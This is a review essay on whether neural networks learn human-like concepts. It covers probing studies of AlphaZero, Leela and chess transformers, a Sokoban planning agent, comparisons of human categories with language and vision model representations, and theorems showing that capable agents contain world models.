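In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic search for human concepts in this network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and programmed 116 more, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and many stages of its training. The probes were sparse, so each could use only a small share of a layer's 16,384 numbers.

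Two controls helped to show what the network had added. The first used probes on the raw board instead of the network's activations. These probes could count each side's pieces, so finding piece counts in AlphaZero's activations is not evidence of what the network learned. The second used probes to predict a random number attached to each position, to check that they could not fit just anything.

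Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network than from the raw board. For many of them, probe accuracy began to rise between steps 16,000 and 32,000 of the million-step training run. From step 64,000 on, probes at the tenth layer and beyond predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

Concepts appeared at different depths in the network. A probe for whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move became more accurate all the way through the network. Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has) were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read later. But a simpler measure of material, the difference in standard piece values, became easier to read with depth, so the late layers still had a measure of who was ahead in material.

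The probes did worst on concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. This is only weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores these concepts, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so information about pawns may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

McGrath and colleagues then did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's estimate of the result from human concepts. When they used only differences in piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 training steps near the values that beginners learn, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9. When they used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space had a small weight and imbalance almost none.

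Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from the games before seeing these results. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the version from 64,000 steps handled king safety better.

A value-based theory would predict most of these findings. Material and king safety help to estimate the outcome of a game, and AlphaZero acquired both. Imbalance added little to the estimate, and a linear probe could not recover it from the late layers. Threats did affect the estimate but also faded in those layers, which makes sense if a separate record of them is no longer useful once the network has taken them into account. But these findings are correlational, so AlphaZero may be using other features that usually accompany the human ones.

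The largest errors also had a pattern. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore this threat because its search plays out captures before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the threat to the queen. Two programs with the same goal can therefore need different distinctions in their evaluations because they search differently.

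The reward also doesn't determine which move a network prefers when several are about equally good. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, the network gave one of Black's standard replies a probability of about 90% in two of four training runs, and gave a different reply over 85% in the other two. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good.

McGrath and colleagues also looked beyond named concepts by breaking the activations into 720 recurring patterns, 36 per layer, without human labels. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that marked how many opposing pieces could reach each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

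### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and the network's activations in a position as a list of numbers, z. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

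For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies the line of play it prefers and others it considers clearly worse. Schut and colleagues looked for the v with the smallest total weight that satisfies

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line) at every step

Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) pass because 5 is greater than 3, and (0, 0, 1) fail because 1 is less than 4. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. As written, the condition also allows all the weights to be zero, so a working version needs the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

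A vector that only measures how well a player is doing could also pass, since the preferred lines lead to better positions. The researchers therefore needed ways to select more specific and useful concepts. They began with positions in which the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version chose different moves, then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these examples and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's own examples had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
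- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on human games. They kept a concept only if its own games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter tests only whether a concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, so a plan that grandmasters know but seldom play could pass it.

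Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The final version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), lists their scores without names:

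| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises and two falls producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure.

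No comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers made that comparison for the student networks. They acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for less natural moves. The scores are consistent with the grandmasters learning either specific new concepts or what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like.

To learn one of the concepts, a player would have to combine the familiar idea of provoking a weakness with a long-term queen sacrifice, an unusual pairing. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that, in one variation, White could give up a queen for a bishop and a knight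 and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another puzzle shows that people distinguish draws that are easy for the opponent to hold from draws that are hard, while AlphaZero does not. AlphaZero chose a move that led to an immediate, certain draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also drew with correct play but gave the opponent a difficult defence, and so a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero learned against an equally strong opponent, so all these moves have the same value for it. A human player has good reason to distinguish them, because a human opponent is more likely to make a mistake in a difficult defence.

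### Unfamiliar starting positions

AlphaZero's late layers encoded some Stockfish concepts less strongly than its early ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), using labelled positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by theme.

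They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Players with ratings above 2,200 annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe:

| Concept | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
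| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| Centre control | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 76% |

On standard chess, accuracy peaked at about 85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network shifts from human concepts to "alien" representations in the layers nearer its output, and that it relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

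A simpler explanation for the decline is that the late layers keep a move's estimated value but not the reasons for it. Suppose a knight outpost raises a move's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 56% in one position, and an open file does the same in another. Once the network has the 56% estimate, it can choose a move without keeping the reason. A probe for outposts would then succeed in early layers and fail in late ones, even if the network had used outposts exactly as a person does. Value-based theories predict this kind of loss. Alternatively, the late layers may retain the concept in a form that these probes cannot detect. To test whether the concept influenced the move, the researchers would need to alter it in an early layer and see whether the move changed.

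Schut and colleagues ran a related test on AlphaZero, using concepts from the same suite. Strengthening a concept in the late layers could improve AlphaZero's performance on the matching puzzles. Their concept vectors also passed 90–100% of the tests in the last shared layer. That figure is not directly comparable with Lomasov's, because the vectors had to separate good lines from bad ones in the same position, and a general estimate of who is winning would help with that. The loss of information was clearer in the part of AlphaZero that estimates the result, which compresses 16,384 numbers to 64 and then expands them to 256. Vectors for the presence of a particular piece passed 99% of tests before this compression and 95% after it. The drop is small but in the direction that value-based theories predict.

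Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10–20% drop in accuracy on Chess960, but across their six concepts and three kinds of probe, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. With only 40 examples per concept, the individual drops are uncertain. If a test used those 40 and another 40 without the concept, chance alone could move an accuracy of 75% by roughly ten points either way. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so there is probably some loss, but the comparisons reuse the same positions and are not independent.

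Even a real loss of accuracy might come from the probe rather than the network. If knight outposts usually occur with particular pawn formations in standard chess, the probe may learn the formations and fail when they change. Probes trained only on Chess960 did not do much better, but they had only 40 examples per concept instead of about 100. The network's own play is stronger evidence for memorisation, because its rating falls from about 2,750 in standard chess to something closer to an amateur's in Chess960.

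### Solutions that Leela finds and abandons

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines what Leela's late layers do by applying the network's final move-choosing step to earlier layers. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped there.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela had the right move but the full network chose a different one. They compared these "forgotten" puzzles with 23,601 that the network solved. Earlier research had found that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Sandmann and colleagues found that this look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles, so the network represented the winning continuation even though it played another move.

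The abandoned solutions were mostly bold, with a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, whereas the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3%. The researchers measured how much each layer favoured concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they changed the activations to counter this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This shows that the preference for safety was overriding the solutions, but not that Leela would play better in general, because a push towards aggression would naturally help on a set made up mostly of sacrifices.

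That preference probably helps on average, since most sacrifices lose. In a tournament among the layers, the network was rated 1,670 when stopped one layer early and 2,268 with the last layer included, so the processing that discards some winning sacrifices also improves play overall. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's other output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Leela had therefore kept a distinction that matters for reward, but its choice of move did not reflect it. In normal play, a search then uses both outputs and can correct some of these mistakes.

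These results are also some evidence that late layers are related to human concepts. In Leela, a familiar preference for safety shaped the final choice. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found another link in Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen skill level. Litman disabled its attention heads one at a time to see which affected a given move. Raising the skill setting from 700 to 2,500 increased the average depth of the influential heads by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer for forks of the king and queen, with the largest increase for forks by a knight. Human tactics are less surprising in Maia-3 than in Leela, however, because Maia-3 learned from human games.

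### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent had no search procedure and no model of the game like MuZero's, but its recurrent network could process each position three times before each move.

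Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts on every square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each concept also had a "never" value, for squares where the event would not happen. Linear probes predicted both concepts much better from the network's activations than from the raw board. The probes for a square used only the 32 numbers that each layer stored for that square, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little.

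Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The agent extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes it began with a short, blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different plan, they could make the agent carry it out, so the agent was using the plans they had read from its activations. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra time to compute.

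The coarsest rung of the ladder would not have predicted these distinctions, because it can group two boards that require the same next move even if every later push is different. The agent kept the later pushes because it had to work out where a move would lead before it could tell whether the move was good. A recurrent network can also carry part of a plan forward to the next step. The same limitation applies to chess, since value-based theories describe what a network's final choice must depend on, but many of the human concepts in these networks are steps on the way to that choice.

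## Everyday categories in people, language models and vision models

Unlike chess concepts, which serve the single purpose of winning, everyday categories such as bird and furniture serve many purposes, so nobody can write down a single reward from which a theory would derive them. Researchers can still compare them with the categories learned by networks trained to predict words or label photographs.

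### Category membership and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s. The datasets cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how well items fit a category, and considered an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for instance.

A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. The researchers took embeddings from the input layer, where a word has no context yet, and from the later layers as the model processed "This is a" followed by the word. They then used k-means, an algorithm that forms groups whose members lie close to the group's centre, to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories.

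Adjusted mutual information measures how closely these groups match the human categories. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The average across models was about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, whereas most newer models only predict the next token. In those newer models, the activations at the word "robin" have to help predict what follows, which may make its category less prominent.

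The input-layer figure is doubtful. A table in the paper's appendix lists no model with a score above 0.29. But the same table gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so the table itself may be wrong.

Agreement was weaker on which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, and correlated this with the human ratings. These are input-layer results for a few of the models:

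| Model | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, and Word2Vec is a much older method that learns from which words occur near each other. The newer models' low scores are based on distances between embeddings, so they don't show how Llama would answer if asked whether a robin is a typical bird.

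### Do models compress more tightly than people?

The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. It rests on a score adapted from rate-distortion theory, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group

I(X; C) is the mutual information between an item and its group, which is higher for finer groupings. The second term measures how spread out the groups are in the model's embeddings. β sets the balance between the two terms and was 1 in the main comparison. The k-means groups scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tested.

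This comparison is close to circular because k-means searches for the groups with the smallest average squared distance to their centres, and that distance is the second term of L. The researchers measured the spread of the human categories in the same embeddings, although those embeddings had no part in forming the categories.

Suppose a model's embeddings place four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 2, the penguin at 8 and the dolphin at 10. K-means with two groups puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the dolphin. Every animal is then 1 from its group's centre, so L = 1 + 1 = 2. People who divide the animals into birds and mammals put the robin with the penguin and the bat with the dolphin. Every animal is then 4 from its group's centre, so L = 1 + 16 = 17. Both partitions use one bit, and the human one has the higher L only because the embeddings separate fliers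 from swimmers.

If researchers measured one model's k-means groups in another model's embeddings, those groups would usually also score worse than the second model's own. If they built a space from human similarity ratings and ran k-means there, the groups it found would probably score better in that space than the language models' groups. The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest possible groups in a model's embeddings, but it does not show that models compress more than people do. A fairer test would compare both sets of groups in a space that had influenced neither.

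L also leaves out what the categories are for. The information bottleneck, one of the two theories behind it, rewards a grouping for preserving information about another variable Y that matters to the user. Shani and colleagues had no such variable, so they used tightness instead. In the animal example, suppose Y is whether the animal lays eggs. The division into birds and mammals then gives the full one bit about Y, while the division into fliers and swimmers gives none. If Y is instead where to look for the animal, the division into fliers and swimmers is better.

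The paper suggests that human categories are adapted to flexible generalisation and causal reasoning, but this can't be tested with L. Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). Earlier work by Zaslavsky and others, which Shani and colleagues cite, did specify what a listener needs to learn from a word, and concluded that names for colours, animals and artefacts are efficient codes.

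### Choosing the odd one out

Another approach is to give people and models the same task. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least similar to the other two. The third object affects which two seem most alike. A tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but milk may go with wine if the third object is wine. The researchers have since collected 4.7 million of these judgments over 1,854 objects, still less than half a percent of the possible triplets.

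A statistical model describes each object by a short list of nonnegative numbers, most of them near zero. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Given three objects, the chance that people pair two of them is proportional to e raised to that pair's similarity. Suppose the dimensions are food and drink, with a table at (0, 0), a tomato at (1, 0), and milk and wine both at (1, 2). When the three objects are the table, tomato and milk, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other pairs 0, so people pair the tomato with milk with probability e/(e + 2), or 58%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5 and the other pairs 1, so the probability of pairing the tomato with milk falls to 2%.

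This method produced 66 dimensions when fitted to the human judgments. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them, including animal-related, food-related, metallic, red, and long or thin. Some concern what an object means to people, such as whether it is valuable or precious and whether it is related to weapons or danger.

Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments from models for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also use images. The judgments again yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret. The dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that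 respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were closer to people's.

The matching number of dimensions is weak evidence by itself. A similar method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for an image classifier, but the two sets were quite different in content.

People agree with each other on only about two-thirds of triplets, which limits how closely a model can match their individual choices. Guessing would match one-third of them. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stayed below the human limit of 67.67% and diverged from people on visual dimensions. Xu, Peng and colleagues found the same kind of gap over about 4,442 concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but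 not sensorimotor features*. Text alone was enough to recover the features of a concept that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do.

Models that take images as well as text can recover many visual distinctions. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several of them rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. An eight-dimensional map built from GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's judgments at 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red versus green was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 in a ten-dimensional map, which shows that the model had kept a distinction the smaller map mostly lost.

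GPT-4o's map was also better than a map built from human ratings at predicting how people sorted rocks into categories. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the model's advantage may come largely from less noise.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

Vision networks can make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices for VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. From each set of three images, they paired the two with the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out.

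Experts judged whether each dimension was visual, such as round or green, or semantic, such as food-related, without knowing where it came from. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual or mixed dimensions. CLIP relied less on visual dimensions, but its training on captions didn't remove the difference from people.

Dimensions with similar labels could also differ. VGG-16 had a dimension that looked animal-related, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The network had probably learned a visual pattern that often accompanies animals. Overall, its similarities between images correlated with people's at 0.55.

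A larger study gives a more favourable picture of what networks share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the image similarities in each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions, then scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other networks. Online raters viewed the highest-scoring images for 1,059 of these dimensions and found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped images by an object or concept, sometimes along with a common appearance.

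The shared dimensions were also closer to human judgments. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half by how widely they were shared, the more shared half predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices and the less shared half predicted 37%. The difference is reliable, but both figures are closer to guessing than to the human limit.

These findings are consistent with VGG-16's visual bias. Dimensions found in only one network contributed about as much to that network's image similarities as the shared dimensions did. A network can therefore group images largely by appearance even though the dimensions it shares with other networks are mostly semantic.

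Training networks on human judgments makes their judgments more like people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a model trained on the odd-one-out data made the same choice as people on 61.7% of new triplets.

### Training on eight classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that a network trained to sort photographs into only eight classes represents them more like a person does than a network trained on 1,000 classes. One might expect the reverse, because a network with only eight classes can in principle treat everything within a class as the same.

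They made the coarse labels from the representations of an existing network, usually CLIP or the older classifier AlexNet. They found the direction in which the network's representations of about 1.3 million photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median along it to get two classes. Splitting on each further direction doubled the number of classes, up to 64. With CLIP, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels and compared them with networks of the same design trained on the original 1,000 classes.

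The researchers scored each network by the rank correlation between its distances for all pairs of objects and the distances in the human odd-one-out data. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP scored higher than one trained on 1,000 classes and every existing network tested, including CLIP itself. The eight-class network was closer to human judgments than the 1,000-class network for 82% of objects. Training on coarse classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, also produced a higher score than training on 1,000 classes with the full set.

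The networks were compared with brain scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched brain activity at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 classes.

Mehta and Bonner also tested whether a coarse-trained network is just a simplified version of the finer, 1,000-class one. They reduced both networks' representations to their strongest directions of variation, keeping between one and 50. With three or more directions, the coarse network was closer to both human judgments and human brain activity. If it had merely discarded detail, the two networks should have scored alike when only a few directions remained, so coarse training must have organised the representation differently.

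The difference may arise partly because the finer network contains the broad distinctions that matter for predicting brain activity but gives them less weight. When a statistical model reweighted each network's features to predict brain activity, coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes but needed up to 32 to match it.

The choice of boundaries mattered more than the number of classes. Models trained on labels based on raw pixels, which reflect brightness and colour layout, agreed less with higher visual areas than untrained models did. Models trained on eight classes defined by hand, one for each combination of natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, matched human brain activity as well as models trained on 1,000 classes, and matched similarity judgments better.

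An eight-class label carries at most three bits, but the placement of the boundaries between classes can reflect a great deal of knowledge. CLIP learned from human captions, so its labels may pass on human distinctions. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on eight or more classes derived from DINOv3, which learned from images without captions or class names, also beat 1,000-class training on similarity judgments.

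These results suggest that training on a coarse objective doesn't necessarily discard what people notice. To separate natural objects from manufactured ones, a network may need to detect fur, leaves and wheels, even if the labels don't mention them. But the comparison hardly tests fine distinctions. Only 205 of the 1,854 objects were living things, so about one random triplet in 750 would contain three of them. Most comparisons are between things as different as a gorilla, an engine and asparagus. Even the scores for separate categories, such as living things, compare each member with objects of every kind. A network could therefore do very well on this test and still confuse a robin with a sparrow. Mehta and Bonner expect that recognising specific objects requires further, finer-grained training.

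### Whose concept?

All these comparisons treat human judgments as a single standard. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, examined how much variation such a standard can leave out. They analysed 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories. The drawings came from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to sketch a given word while a neural network tries to recognise it.

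People's drawings of doughnuts converged on one form, but the median concept had two. People drew pizza as a slice or a whole pie, and telephones as landlines or one of several kinds of smartphone. An average of the two pizza forms would look like neither. The form most similar to a pizza slice was a drawing of a triangle, and whole pizzas ranked far lower.

Some of this variation has little to do with concepts. The two main forms of fish drawings faced left and right, and someone who draws pizza as a triangle doesn't think pizza is a triangle. The differences between countries are more informative. When Pera and colleagues linked countries that favoured similar forms, the links formed regional groups such as South America and post-Soviet Eurasia. These links matched cultural similarities from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, 32% better than links based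 on word embeddings did.

The word-based measure was at a disadvantage, however, because it used each country's main language and so could not distinguish Australia from the United States. The drawings were also not representative of people worldwide, because Americans made 41.3% of them and the dataset included only those that the neural network had recognised.

The odd-one-out data have a similar problem because they combine the choices of 12,340 people into one set of dimensions. If half of these people always pair a tomato with milk and the other half always pair milk with wine, the combined model gives each pair a probability of 50%, as if everyone were undecided. Marti and colleagues found at least ten to thirty versions of common concepts, which suggests that such splits are not rare. Even a network that predicted the most popular choice for every triplet would mispredict individual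 people's choices about a third of the time.

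## Arguments that capable agents must share abstractions

People and networks share many everyday categories, but this may be only because most of those networks learned from photographs and text that people had produced. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its origin, would have to draw many of the same distinctions. One argument is that an agent can't succeed at a wide range of tasks if it drops the distinctions those tasks depend on. The other is that some summaries of a physical system are so much better than the alternatives that very different agents should all find them.

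### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices can reveal how its environment works. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has goals instead of rewards. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, to complete several steps in order, or to do either of two things. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

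From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot's building has a ramp, and driving forward at the bottom gets the robot up with a probability of 0.7. The goal is to make ten attempts and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these. It can't influence how the attempts turn out, so it should commit to the more likely result. When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 65%. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%. A perfect robot therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 6 to 7, which it would do only if the ramp probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch between 69 and 70 narrows the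 range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect robot may switch slightly early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that manages only half the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 51 could be wrong by up to 0.14 about a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.014 if it does as well on goals up to depth 5,001. The error can be larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. At depth 51, the bound for a probability of 0.01 is 0.028, nearly three times the probability itself, so this agent may treat the event as impossible.

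The argument does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such goals places no useful limit on the transition probabilities. They make a related criticism of Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

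In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven competence by defining, for each transition, a set of goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. An agent's performance on those goals can therefore be evidence about that part of its model.

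This theorem takes the set of states as given. If the states include wall colour, then the goals include reaching a square with red walls, and a robot that treats red and blue walls as the same will fail at some goals. If the goals involve only positions, and colour doesn't affect movement, the proof recovers only the probabilities of moving between positions. The theorem therefore shows that an agent must keep every distinction it is tested on, but not which distinctions it should be tested on.

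The recovered model may also lack the direction of causation, which people usually include in their models. Suppose fire and smoke always appear in the same time step. The transition probabilities are then the same whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is the cause. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment itself changes.

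### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumed that the agent sees the full state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two sides of every either-or goal always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

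Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The goal of succeeding at most seven times in ten covers many sequences of successes and failures, while the simpler goals compare only two, such as several successes in a row and a single failure. At the ramp, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, which is more than the 0.3 for one failure, while four in a row have a probability of 0.24. An optimal robot will therefore choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. Those two choices imply that the ramp's probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

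The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so a robot that moves at random will eventually make its ten attempts at the ramp, whether or not it can tell where it is. The only decision that affects its success is which result to commit to at the start. To make that decision well for every r, it has to know the ramp's probability, even though it will never see whether it has met the goal.

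This works only because the goals refer to the true states. If they refer to the robot's observations instead, a robot that sees the same image everywhere can be optimal without knowing anything about the ramp. Cifuentes does not settle which probabilities an observer could recover in that case, and notes that rewarding speed might also invalidate the result. Real agents get most of their feedback through their senses, so goals about observations seem more relevant to which distinctions they would share.

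### Bets and merged histories

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from observations and asks which histories an agent can merge while still performing well. Each goal is a bet defined by a sequence of actions and an event the agent might observe, much like the tests that define predictive states. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and then the actions are carried out.

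For example, the robot is at the fork, and a sign that is now out of sight pointed left or right. The bet is on whether the robot will find the desk if it turns left. The probability that it will is 0.75 if the sign pointed left and 0.25 if the sign pointed right. The margin m is the distance of this probability from one half, so it is 0.25 in both cases.

Regret here means the share of the best achievable success rate that the agent gives up. The right bet wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w therefore lowers its success rate by 2m × w. Dividing by the best achievable rate gives

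regret = w × 2m / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

The fraction grows with m, so for every bet with a margin of at least γ, the regret is at least w × c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

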